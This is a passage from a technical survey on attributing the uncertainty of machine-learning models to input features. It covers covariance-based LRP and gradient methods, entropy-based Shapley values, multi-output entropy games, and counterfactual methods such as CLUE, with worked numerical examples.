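A feature contributes on its own only if it is present in the input and the members disagree about its weight. A pair contributes if the members' disagreements about the two weights are correlated. For piecewise linear networks, CovGI equals half the second derivative of the variance with respect to the two features, multiplied by their values, so the scores measure how the variance curves around the input.

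A feature with the value zero therefore never gets a score. This is a problem because engineers often centre their data so that zero means "average", and an average value can still be a reason for doubt. For one experiment, Bley and colleagues replaced each input x with four inputs, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, so that at least one would always be nonzero.

### A worked example

Suppose four members each add up the contributions of three features, A, B and C:

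| Member | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The mean output is 3 and the variance is 0.25. The covariances between the columns are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The nine entries add up to 0.25, as conservation requires. Some entries are negative because C always partly offsets B. When a member adds 1 for B, it subtracts 0.5 for C.

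A table of pairs soon becomes too large to read. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 input values, and so more than 22 billion pairs. Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the table to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps only the entries that belong to a single feature. The marginal summary splits each shared entry equally between its two features, which is the same as adding up each column. Neither requires computing the whole table.

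| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to the prediction | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Diagonal summary of the variance | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Marginal summary of the variance | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A accounts for the whole prediction and none of the uncertainty, so an explanation of the prediction alone would leave out B and C. The diagonal scores add up to five times the variance, and because they can never be negative, they make C look like a source of uncertainty. The marginal scores add up to the variance and show that C reduces uncertainty. Without C, the outputs would be 4, 2, 4 and 2, with a variance of 1.

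Other methods can also produce the marginal summary. If the members are linear and have no constant term, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores when applied directly to the variance, and Gradient × Input gives exactly twice those scores. The covariance adds the table of pairs, which makes it possible to leave out the shared entries. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) leaves them out and defines an ensemble's uncertainty attribution as the diagonal.

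### Rotating the features

Bley and colleagues attribute uncertainty to input features, such as pixels or table columns. Applying their formula to features inside a network raises a problem that their paper doesn't discuss but that a small calculation can show.

In an example with only A and B, the two features are units in a hidden layer that all four members share. Every member gives A a weight of 3, while the weight for B alternates between 1 and −1 across members. Both units have a value of 1, so the outputs are 4, 2, 4 and 2. The mean prediction of 3 comes entirely from A, and the variance of 1 comes entirely from B.

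Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match:

p = (A + B)/√2, with weights (3 ± 1)/√2

q = (A − B)/√2, with weights (3 ∓ 1)/√2

The value of p is √2, so it contributes 4, 2, 4 and 2. The value of q is zero, so it contributes nothing. Unit p now accounts for the whole prediction and all the variance, although every member's output is unchanged. Both explanations satisfy conservation, and the diagonal and marginal summaries agree in each. Someone who saw only the rotated version would conclude that the same feature was responsible for both the prediction and its uncertainty.

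The diagonal summary does worse on another input, where A is 1 and B is 0. Every member outputs 3, so the variance is zero. In the rotated units, p contributes 2, 1, 2 and 1, while q contributes 1, 2, 1 and 2. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the diagonal summary shows two sources of doubt even though the members agree completely. The marginal summary correctly gives both a score of zero, because the covariance of −0.25 cancels each variance.

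The calculation also depends on the members sharing a hidden layer. Separately trained networks have different hidden units, so unit 12 in one member has no particular relation to unit 12 in another, and a covariance between their contributions would mean little. Input features avoid this problem because every member receives the same ones. Attributing disagreement to internal features requires either a shared layer or a way to match features between members.

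### The feature-flipping test

Bley and colleagues compared explanations by removing input features, starting with the highest-scoring, and recording how quickly the variance fell. They replaced each removed value with a plausible one given the remaining features, and summarised each run by the area under the variance curve, where lower is better. The test is similar to the one in which Chormai and colleagues removed patches from images.

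They used seven data sets with numerical targets, including house prices in California, wine ratings, bicycle rentals in Seoul, the release years of songs and electricity prices in France. For each one they trained ten networks with three hidden layers, and they averaged the score over the 100 test examples with the highest variance. They then repeated the test with ten Monte Carlo dropout passes through a single network. The averages over the seven data sets were:

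| Method | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient × Input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients applied to the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
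| Gradient alone | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP with the diagonal summary has the best average in both columns, but sampled Shapley values did better on kin8nm, a set of simulated robot-arm data, where they scored 0.357 for the ensemble against 0.375 for CovLRP. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

The covariance by itself seems to have helped very little. CovGI with the marginal summary performed almost the same as plain Gradient × Input. The algebra explains why: one method's feature scores should be about twice the other's, and doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. For LRP, too, the marginal version was only slightly better than the plain one on the ensemble. The improvement came from dropping the shared entries.

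The diagonal summary did better even though it breaks conservation. Bley and colleagues suggest that this is because interactions between features hold only near the original input, so they become unreliable as the test removes more features. The worked example shows how the diagonal summary can do better. It ranks the features B, C, A, and removing them in that order (by setting their contributions to zero) gives variances of 0.25, 0 and 0. The marginal summary ranks them B, A, C, which gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0. C reduced disagreement only because it offset B. Once B is removed, C is the only remaining source of disagreement, so removing it before A improves the score.

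The test therefore favours a summary that finds every feature the members disagree about, which suits an engineer who wants a list of them. But the diagonal's score for C is misleading for someone asking why this prediction's variance is 0.25, because removing C alone would quadruple the variance.

### Finding gaps in the training data

Attributing disagreement to features could help an engineer decide which training data to collect. Bley and colleagues tested this with CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for features such as hats and eyeglasses. They removed every picture with eyeglasses and trained an ensemble of five networks to classify the remaining faces as male or female. They then trained a copy of this ensemble further on the removed pictures. They repeated the procedure for hats with a separate pair of ensembles.

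For each feature, they chose the 100 test pictures showing it whose variance had fallen most after the extra training, and explained them using CovLRP with the diagonal summary. They then used outlines of hats, glasses, hair and other parts of each picture to add up the pixel scores for each part. Before the extra training, the eyeglasses or hat was a main source of the variance. Afterwards, its contribution fell sharply, which accounted for most of the overall reduction in variance. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98% to 98.3% for hats.

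The cause of the uncertainty was known in advance here, which is rare. But the researchers selected the pictures where adding eyeglasses or hats to the training data had helped most, so the result applies to clear cases. An engineer looking for an unknown gap in the training data would have to start from all the pictures with uncertain predictions, including those where the uncertainty had other causes.

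In another experiment, Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks to predict hourly electricity prices in Germany from past prices, renewable production and demand. In February 2020, storm Sabine caused very high wind production, and the ensemble's variance rose. When the researchers examined pairs of features, the strongest interactions were around midnight, between high renewable production and low demand. They therefore looked at residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. Across the whole month, variance tended to be high when residual demand was low. Scores for single features would have shown that both inputs mattered, but not that they mattered in combination.

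They interpret the result as an insight into price volatility, suggesting that when renewable production is high and demand is low, fossil-fuel plants may sell below cost to avoid the expense of reducing output. That is plausible, but the variance they explained measures disagreement between networks, not market volatility. The networks were trained on data from 2019. If windy nights with low demand were rare that year, the networks would disagree about prices on such nights even if those prices were perfectly predictable.

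### Sensitivity to an input

The "gradient alone" row in the table of test results represents an older approach. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how quickly each part of the uncertainty changes when an input changes. For input i, they average the size of the gradient over N test examples:

I_i = (1/N) Σ_n |∂σ/∂x_i|

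The method calculates this once with σ as the epistemic standard deviation and once with σ as the aleatoric one, so unlike CovLRP, it covers both kinds of uncertainty. It uses a network with a probability distribution over its weights and an extra random input that represents unmeasured influences. Varying the random input while the weights stay fixed shows the aleatoric part. Averaging over the random input and then varying the weights shows the epistemic part. With 200 draws of each, every test example needs 40,000 passes through the network.

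They first tried a formula with known sources of uncertainty:

y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Here x₁ sets the shape of the curve and x₂ sets the amount of noise. With 500 training points, the epistemic part was sensitive mainly to x₁ and the aleatoric part mainly to x₂, as it should be.

On data from a power station, air temperature and pressure had the largest effect on the aleatoric uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues suggest that both influence combustion in complex ways that the recorded inputs don't fully capture, so measuring related quantities might reduce this uncertainty. On data from a ship's gas turbine, the air temperature and pressure at the compressor inlet had little effect on the prediction but a large effect on the epistemic uncertainty. Neither varied in the data set, so the model had no evidence of what would happen if they changed.

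The turbine example shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The two constant inputs need not contribute to the uncertainty of predictions on the data set. Centring the data would set these inputs to zero, so the covariance method would give them a score of zero. Their high sensitivity means that uncertainty would rise quickly if either value changed. This is useful for deciding which sensors to monitor, but it doesn't explain the uncertainty of a given prediction.

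The two can even give opposite results. In the formula above, the noise is greatest at x₂ = 0, where its standard deviation is 3, but the gradient there is zero because the curve is flat at its peak. The gradient is steepest near x₂ = π, where the noise disappears. Depeweg and colleagues average over many examples, which makes this less of a problem for a general ranking of inputs. For single examples, it may help explain why the gradient had the worst average in both of Bley and colleagues' tests. Depeweg and colleagues also acknowledge that the method analyzes each input separately, so it can't show effects like C offsetting B.

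### Noise that the network predicts itself

A covariance across members can't explain noise in the data. If every member predicts the same mean and the same large amount of noise, all the covariances are zero. But when a network outputs an estimate of the noise, that estimate is much easier to explain than disagreement, because it is a single output like any other.

Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give an ordinary network for numerical predictions a second output. One output is the mean μ and the other is the variance σ². Training minimises the average of

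log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

The first term penalises large variances and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the variance. If the squared error is typically 4, the average loss is lowest, at about 2.39, when σ² is also 4. Predicting a variance of 1 gives an average loss of 4, and predicting 16 gives about 3.02. The network can therefore learn how much noise to expect for each input without noise labels. Training on this formula from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train the mean on its squared error and then switch to the full formula.

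They then apply ordinary attribution methods to σ². In their main test, 70 of the 75 inputs affected the mean and the other five affected only the noise. On average over a sample of test examples, approximate Shapley values for the variance were highest for those five inputs. Explaining the mean didn't reveal them. The rankings were less accurate on single examples, where, with the same kind of noise, an average of 70% of the top five inputs were noise inputs, and the five noise inputs received 44% of the total score. With a simpler noise formula, these figures were 85% and 75%. Random scores would get about 7% on both measures.

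They also built images from two handwritten digits, one white and one grey. The white digit set the mean of the target number and the grey digit set the standard deviation of its noise. When they explained the variance with LRP, 94% of the score fell on the grey digit and 3% on the white one. With integrated gradients, only 38% fell on the grey digit and 62% on the white one. They applied both methods to the same network, so the choice of method alone could change which digit appeared to be the main source of the noise.

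These tests make the task easier than usual because different inputs control the mean and the noise, and the image network has separate branches for its two outputs. Iversen and colleagues expect the two sets of inputs to overlap in real data. The explanation can also only be as good as the learned variance. On a real data set of 1,599 red wines, disturbing the three inputs with the highest scores barely changed how well the predicted variance tracked the network's errors, which they attribute to the shortage of data.

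If each member of an ensemble output a mean and a variance, each feature could have both an epistemic and an aleatoric score, as in the invented table for the blurred wolf. The epistemic scores would come from explaining the variance of the means with the marginal summary, and the aleatoric scores from explaining each member's σ² directly and averaging those explanations.

In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained such an ensemble for a simulated spacecraft but attributed only the mean and the predicted noise. A gyroscope measures how fast a spacecraft rotates, and small errors build up, reaching about 30 degrees in the simulation after a little over three hours. A network read one second of data from the gyroscope and two star trackers, which determine orientation from the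 positions of stars and don't drift. For each of three axes, it predicted a correction and the logarithm of its variance. The corrections reduced the average error by about 91%.

Integrated gradients ranked the inputs in nearly the same order for both outputs. The gyroscope readings dominated, especially those for the y-axis, and the star trackers had almost no effect. Both outputs also depended on similar moments within the second, although the scores for the variance were slightly more spread out. When the researchers added noise, vibration, bias and gaps to the sensor data, the predicted variance rose but its attributions kept much the same pattern. They conclude that the network became less certain because the same readings were noisier, not because it relied on different ones.

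In this case, explaining the noise separately would have revealed little about the inputs beyond what an explanation of the correction had already shown. This may be partly because the outputs come from one network and probably share most of its calculations. Attributing the logarithm of the variance also changes what the scores mean. If two inputs each double the variance, each gets a score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Together they raise the variance from 1 to 4, but the scores don't show how much of that increase of 3 is due to each input.

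De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues leave the attribution of disagreement to future work, although their results suggest it would be useful. Disagreement between the five members distinguished normal from disturbed conditions more clearly than the predicted noise did. The paper is inconsistent about whether the members had trained on disturbed data, which would affect this comparison. They also caution that the star trackers may have scored low either because the network doesn't use them or because their information overlaps with the gyroscope's. Retraining without the star trackers would help determine which explanation is right.

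## How is entropy attributed to features?

The covariance method works because a variance expands into products of the members' outputs. Entropy contains logarithms and doesn't expand this way, so methods for attributing it tend to use the Shapley value, which requires only the model's uncertainty with different subsets of features present. These methods divide one uncertainty score among the features, so they separate kinds of uncertainty only if each kind already has its own score.

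### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group of cooperating players. In model explanation, the players are features, and any set of them is a coalition. A value function v gives the payoff v(S) of each coalition S, such as the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. With d features, feature j gets

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

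where the sum covers every coalition that excludes j. The difference in payoffs is what j adds to the coalition. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the members of S come before j and everyone else comes after, so the score is an average over orders, as in the Shapley–Shubik method.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency, or conservation, means that the scores add up to the payoff with all features minus the payoff with none. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom means that a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero. Linearity means that a feature's scores for separate parts of the uncertainty add up to its score for the total.

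The axioms don't specify which payoff to use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) give an example in which two independent features, X and Z, are the mean and standard deviation of an outcome. X gets the whole score if the payoff is the average prediction, while Z gets the whole score if the payoff is the average entropy of the outcome.

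### Entropy as the payoff

The method of Watson and colleagues, known as InfoSHAP, holds the features in S at their actual values, lets the others vary, and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

v(S) = average of H(Y | x_S, other features)

Suppose an outcome is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 or e (about 2.718) depending on a binary feature X1, which takes each value half the time. Another feature, X2, is irrelevant. A Gaussian's entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is 1.419 nats in the quieter case and 2.419 in the noisier one. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) When X1 selects the noisier case, the payoffs are:

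| Features known | Payoff in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 1.919 |
| X1 | 2.419 |
| X2 | 1.919 |
| Both | 2.419 |

X1 adds 0.5 nats of entropy whether it comes before or after X2, so X1 gets +0.5 nats and X2 gets 0. In the lower-noise case, X1 gets −0.5 nats.

These scores explain only why a prediction's uncertainty differs from the population average. If every prediction had an entropy of 5 nats, every feature would get a score of zero. The scores also depend on the makeup of the population. If X1 selected the noisier case 90% of the time, the average entropy would be 2.319 nats, and X1's score for the noisier case would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the model and the input were unchanged. The covariance method doesn't depend on the population, because it divides the whole variance of a single prediction.

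Watson and colleagues also define a game whose payoff is the entropy of the outcome given only the features in S. Without X1, the outcome follows an equal mixture of the two Gaussians. If both have the same mean, the mixture's entropy is about 2.08 nats, so X1 gets +0.34 in the noisier case and −0.66 in the quieter one. Both games satisfy the axioms. Watson and colleagues used the average-entropy game in their experiments. It needs only the model's ordinary predictions, whereas the other game needs a new predictive distribution for every coalition.

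Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is more likely. If learning a feature's value changes the probability of "yes" from 40% to 60%, the entropy stays the same, so the feature adds nothing to that coalition even though it reverses the prediction.

### Tests of InfoSHAP

These scores can be used to find which input has changed since training. Watson and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on breast cancer, diabetes, radar and sonar data, then added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature in the test data. The altered feature received large positive or negative scores, although its values rarely left the range seen in training. A negative score means the altered value made the model more certain than usual, so an engineer who looked only for features that increase uncertainty could miss some effects of the change.

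They also tested whether the method could select the features that determine noise. Five of the ten inputs controlled the outcome's mean, and the other five controlled its variance. One model predicted the mean, and another predicted the logarithm of the first model's squared error. Each model's scores clustered around zero for the five inputs irrelevant to it. For Gaussian noise, entropy is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, so attributing the error model's output is equivalent to attributing entropy, up to a factor of two. When the researchers deleted half the input values at random, the scores still ranked relevant inputs above irrelevant ones with an accuracy of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance.

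To judge whether a feature matters across a whole data set, Watson and colleagues compute its scores on examples held out from training and take an interval that covers, say, 90% of them. A new example's score will then fall in the interval with at least 90% probability. A narrow interval around zero suggests that the feature is uninformative but doesn't prove it.

InfoSHAP can also use either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty as the payoff. For pairs of similar handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to split the entropy into these two parts and attributed each part to pixels. Judging the maps by eye, they found that the epistemic scores highlighted recognisable details, such as the odd angle of an 8, while the aleatoric scores were more scattered.

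### Predictions with several outputs

A weather forecast might give one temperature for noon and another for 1 p.m. Explaining the uncertainty of each separately leaves out how they depend on each other. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends InfoSHAP to forecasts with several outputs, using three games. The marginal game explains the entropy of each output alone, the sequential game explains the entropy of each output once the earlier ones are known, and the joint game explains the entropy of all the outputs together.

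The chain rule of entropy connects the sequential and joint games:

H(Y₁, Y₂ | x) = H(Y₁ | x) + H(Y₂ | Y₁, x)

Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's sequential scores add up to its joint score. The sequential scores show where in the forecast the feature's effect occurs. Subtracting its joint score from the sum of its marginal scores gives its effect on the total correlation, the measure of dependence that FactorVAE penalises.

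Suppose both temperatures are Gaussian with a variance of 1, and a feature sets their correlation ρ to 0 or 0.8 with equal chance. Their joint entropy is

ln(2πe) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²)

The last term is 0 when ρ = 0 and −0.511 when ρ = 0.8, so its average is −0.255. At 0.8, the feature's scores in nats are:

| Game | Noon | 1 p.m. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential | 0 | −0.255 | −0.255 |
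| Joint | – | – | −0.255 |

Each temperature on its own is equally uncertain at both correlations, so the marginal game gives the feature a score of zero. At a correlation of 0.8, learning the noon temperature reduces the standard deviation for 1 p.m. from 1 to 0.6. The feature's effect on total correlation is +0.255. Reversing the order of the outputs would move the sequential score to noon without changing the joint score.

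Better axioms wouldn't fix the marginal game. According to Koenen and colleagues, *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari and colleagues, 2026) proved that any method that keeps the Shapley axioms for a list of outputs must treat each output separately. The joint game avoids this restriction because its payoff is a single number.

A negative joint score doesn't necessarily mean less risk. If the two outputs were electricity demand in neighbouring hours, the variance of total demand would be 2 at a correlation of 0 and 3.6 at 0.8. A supplier that has to cover the total would face more uncertainty at 0.8, where the feature's joint score is negative.

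### From bicycle rentals to electricity demand

Koenen and colleagues first tested the games on simulated forecasts in which they controlled what each feature did. A feature that affected only the mean got zero in every game. A feature that affected only the correlations got zero in the marginal game but had the largest negative effect in the sequential one.

They then used NGBoost, a decision-tree method that predicts a whole probability distribution, to forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. Whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on their joint entropy. Humidity and temperature at 6 a.m. showed the opposite pattern. On one weekend day, the morning temperature reduced the joint entropy and made the blocks much more dependent on one another, effects that the marginal game could not have separated.

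The last test compared two models that forecast electricity demand over 12 two-hour blocks. The researchers trained one, a network called DeepAR, on the demand data and used the other, the pretrained Chronos-T5, without further training. They measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that concerned dependence between blocks. This share was much larger for Chronos-T5, although the models were about equally accurate (average errors were 0.130 for Chronos-T5 and 0.127 for DeepAR).

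Koenen and colleagues had to estimate these entropies from sampled forecasts. For DeepAR, two estimation methods agreed closely with a reference based on the model's own formulas. Chronos-T5 has no such reference, and the two estimates differed substantially. Both indicated more dependence in Chronos-T5 than in DeepAR, but how much more is uncertain. Greater dependence also doesn't show that the dependence Chronos-T5 predicts is correct.

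### Filling in absent features

A network usually can't run with an input missing, so every coalition needs substitute values for its absent features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two ways to choose them. Interventional filling draws them from the absent features' overall distribution. Observational filling draws them from cases that match the present features.

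The two approaches disagree when features are correlated. Suppose that X2 in the Gaussian example always equals X1, as if two sensors measured the same thing, but the model uses only X1. Interventional filling gives credit only to the sensor the model uses, so the scores are still 0.5 and 0. Observational filling gives credit to any sensor that carries information about the noise, even if the model doesn't use it. Knowing X2 reveals X1, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, and each gets 0.25 on average.

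Interventional filling can also create impossible inputs, such as two identical sensors with different readings. This may be a bigger problem for uncertainty than for predictions, because a good uncertainty estimate should rise on unfamiliar inputs, including those the explanation method creates. Observational filling avoids such inputs but requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, which is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates this distribution with pretrained models for tables.

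Watson and colleagues compared five filling methods on four correlated features whose true entropy scores they could calculate. No method was best in every case, but those that took the correlations into account tended to do better when the correlations were strong. Koenen and colleagues used interventional filling in all their experiments, so their rental results may be based partly on combinations of weather and season that never occur.

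Another option is to train the model itself to fill in the gaps. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) did this in *EXPOSURE* for networks that play tic-tac-toe and a small version of Minesweeper. They hid random squares during training, and the networks learned to predict them from the visible ones. The games are small enough to calculate exact attribution scores. When the scores attributed the entropy of the network's predictions for the hidden squares, the rank correlation between estimated and exact scores was between 0.56 and 0.76. When they attributed the variance caused by the game's own randomness, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.85, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 for two simpler ways of handling hidden squares. Even in games with 9 or 16 squares, errors in filling in hidden squares can noticeably change which squares seem most important.

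### The number of coalitions

Exact Shapley values require the payoff of every coalition, and each extra feature doubles their number. With 40 features, there are more than 500 billion coalitions to consider for each feature. Watson and colleagues point out that the formula gives very small and very large coalitions much more weight than medium-sized ones, so about 0.1% of the coalitions, which is still more than 500 million, carry half the total weight.

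In practice, researchers estimate the scores from a sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to sampled coalitions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to output all the scores for an input at once. Each explanation then takes little compute, but the added network is another possible source of error.

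Koenen and colleagues instead reduced the number of players by combining the 87 inputs of their electricity models into six groups: the hour, the weekday, the month, and three periods of past demand. This left 64 coalitions. With 25 sets of substitute values per coalition and 1,000 sampled forecasts per set, explaining one forecast still took about 1.6 million samples. The explanation can show that the last 24 hours of demand increased the uncertainty, but not which of those hours were responsible.

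### Other kinds of players

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) treats the ambiguous phrases in a prompt, rather than the inputs, as players. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", the man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. The method uses a language model to find such phrases and write possible clarifications, then measures how much the entropy of the answers falls as it clarifies different combinations of phrases. A phrase is "absent" until it has been clarified, so the original prompt is the baseline and the method never has to delete words.

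A simpler method scores each phrase by how much entropy falls when it is clarified after all the others. Like suppressing features one at a time, this can miss a shared contribution. If clarifying either of two phrases would remove the same 1 bit of entropy, the simpler method gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each ½ bit. On a test of whether sentences were ambiguous, the simpler method scored 0.49, about chance level, and the Shapley version scored 0.78. On a set of trivia questions, the scores were 0.50 and 0.66.

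Shapley values can also be computed for features inside a network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) computes them for a network's own units, and *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) does so for higher-level concepts. Both explain outputs rather than entropy. Using a concept such as "rising trend" also requires deciding what the data would look like without it.

An SAE feature can be suppressed or set to its average strength. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that the choice changes the results. Suppressing a feature has no effect on tokens where it is inactive, but setting it to its average switches it on there. Suppression is therefore more practical for Shapley values, because only features active somewhere in the text need to be players. It also changes the baseline from a typical input to a layer with those features removed, a state the model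 may never encounter in normal use.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) come close to a Shapley analysis of learned features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one position in a language model, removed different combinations of them, and measured a behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. They left the rest of the layer's activity unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so their results concern only those 16 features.

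The researchers tested how well the features' separate effects add up to their joint effect. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, adding the separate effects typically left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% when they rotated the same 16 directions. SAE features did better than rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. This supports using SAE features as players, because a single score per feature describes a nearly additive system well. The separate effects explained much less when the researchers added 16 features to steer Llama-3.1 8B on a set of exam questions. They left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

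Ma and colleagues give every coalition of features the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. With 16 features, the effect of a feature on its own has a weight of 1/16 in its Shapley value but 1/32,768 in an equally weighted average. Equally weighted scores also may not add up to the total effect of all the features. Replacing Ma and colleagues' behaviour scores with the entropy of the next token, and using Shapley weights, would attribute entropy to learned features. This would take at most 65,536 runs of the model's later layers per prompt, but no published study appears to have done it. Roberts and colleagues have the most similar target, since they use learned concepts to explain entropy-based uncertainty.

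Such scores would also depend on how finely the SAE divides its features. Suppose a model's next-token entropy rises by 1 bit if a text contains hedged wording, a rare name or both. When both are present, each feature gets a Shapley value of ½ bit. If a larger SAE splits "hedged wording" into two features, either of which is enough to raise the entropy, the three features get ⅓ bit each. The two hedged-wording features then get ⅔ bit in total, although the language model hasn't changed.

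## Can learned factors and concepts name the source of uncertainty?

Attributing uncertainty to pixels or words shows where in an input it comes from, but a person still has to work out what those pixels or words have in common. *Identifying the Sources of Uncertainty in Object Classification* (Pérez Rey et al., 2020) uses a disentangled representation, which has separate units for separate factors, to indicate which outside variables, such as viewpoint or lighting, contribute most to a classifier's uncertainty about a picture. A photographer who knows that the viewpoint is the problem can take another picture from a different angle.

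To name the source of uncertainty, such a method needs units that each encode a single factor, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier's entropy is 0.9 bits because it can't distinguish a chair from a stool, and a VAE (a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them) has one unit for viewpoint and one for lighting. Giving the viewpoint unit other common values and decoding the results lowers the classifier's average entropy to 0.3 bits. Doing the same with lighting lowers it only to 0.85, so viewpoint is the main source of uncertainty. If each unit mixed the two factors, changing either one could lower the entropy, and "viewpoint" would be the wrong name for both.

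The VAE in this example is also separate from the classifier. The VAE's units describe the picture, and the classifier may not represent viewpoint and lighting separately.

### Changing the input until the uncertainty falls

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, also search a VAE's codes, but they don't need the units to be disentangled. Their method, CLUE, looks for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model certain. It works as follows:

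1. The VAE's encoder turns the uncertain input x₀ into a code z.
2. The decoder turns z back into an input, and the classifier computes its uncertainty about that input.
3. The method adjusts z to lower the sum of this uncertainty and the distance from x₀.
4. After at most 35 rounds, it decodes the final code and highlights what has changed.

In symbols, it minimises

L(z) = H(y | decoded z) + λ · |decoded z − x₀|

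where λ sets the price of changing the input. Changing the pixels directly, without a VAE, can also make the classifier certain, but the result tends to look like the original picture with noise added. Searching through codes keeps the method close to images that resemble the training data.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9 because of a small gap at the top, and the model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Closing the gap lowers the entropy to 0.1 and adds a distance penalty of 0.3, for a total of 0.4. Redrawing the digit as a clear 1 lowers the entropy to 0.02 but adds a penalty of 2, for a total of 2.02. CLUE closes the gap because that gives the lower total.

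Widening the gap to make a clear 4 might also score 0.4. A reader who sees only one of these changes could conclude that the digit was really a 9 with a piece missing. Antorán and colleagues therefore suggest running the search several times from slightly different codes. *δ-CLUE* (2021) looks for a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original code, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that summarises changes across many inputs.

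Changing an input until a classifier becomes certain doesn't prove that the change addressed a real ambiguity. To test whether it did, Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on real data, drew artificial data from it, and trained a new classifier and a new VAE on the artificial data. Because they knew the process that generated the data, they could determine how ambiguous each altered input really was. They also checked whether the classifier's errors fell, as an indirect measure of epistemic uncertainty.

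The score combines the improvement and the size of the change, and runs from 0 (best) to 1. On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.50 for U-FIDO, which replaces selected inputs with their expected values, and 0.68 for a single step along the gradient. On law-school data, which has only four inputs, U-FIDO scored 0.51 and CLUE 0.64. CLUE had the best score in four of the ten comparisons. A second set of ten comparisons measured how plausible the changed inputs were. The paper reports that CLUE was best in eight of these, but its table shows six wins and a tie.

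The strongest evidence for CLUE comes from a user study. Ten machine-learning graduate students saw one example on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain on a third. They answered 18 questions for each method. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain example, 62% when it was either picked from real data by other people or random, and 53% when it came from the gradient step. CLUE's examples evidently helped the students predict the model's uncertainty, but they didn't have to name the source of that uncertainty. Part of the advantage may also come from CLUE's ability to create a close match when the real data contained none.

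### From a code to the words behind it

In CLUE, the VAE sits outside the classifier. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *CUE*, insert one into a text classifier instead, between the language model that represents the text and the layer that chooses a label. They first train the classifier and freeze its weights. The inserted VAE then learns to rebuild the text's representation e as a slightly different one, e′. Its training rewards four things:

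- e′ stays close to e.
- The predicted probabilities stay close to the original ones.
- The entropy of the new prediction rises.
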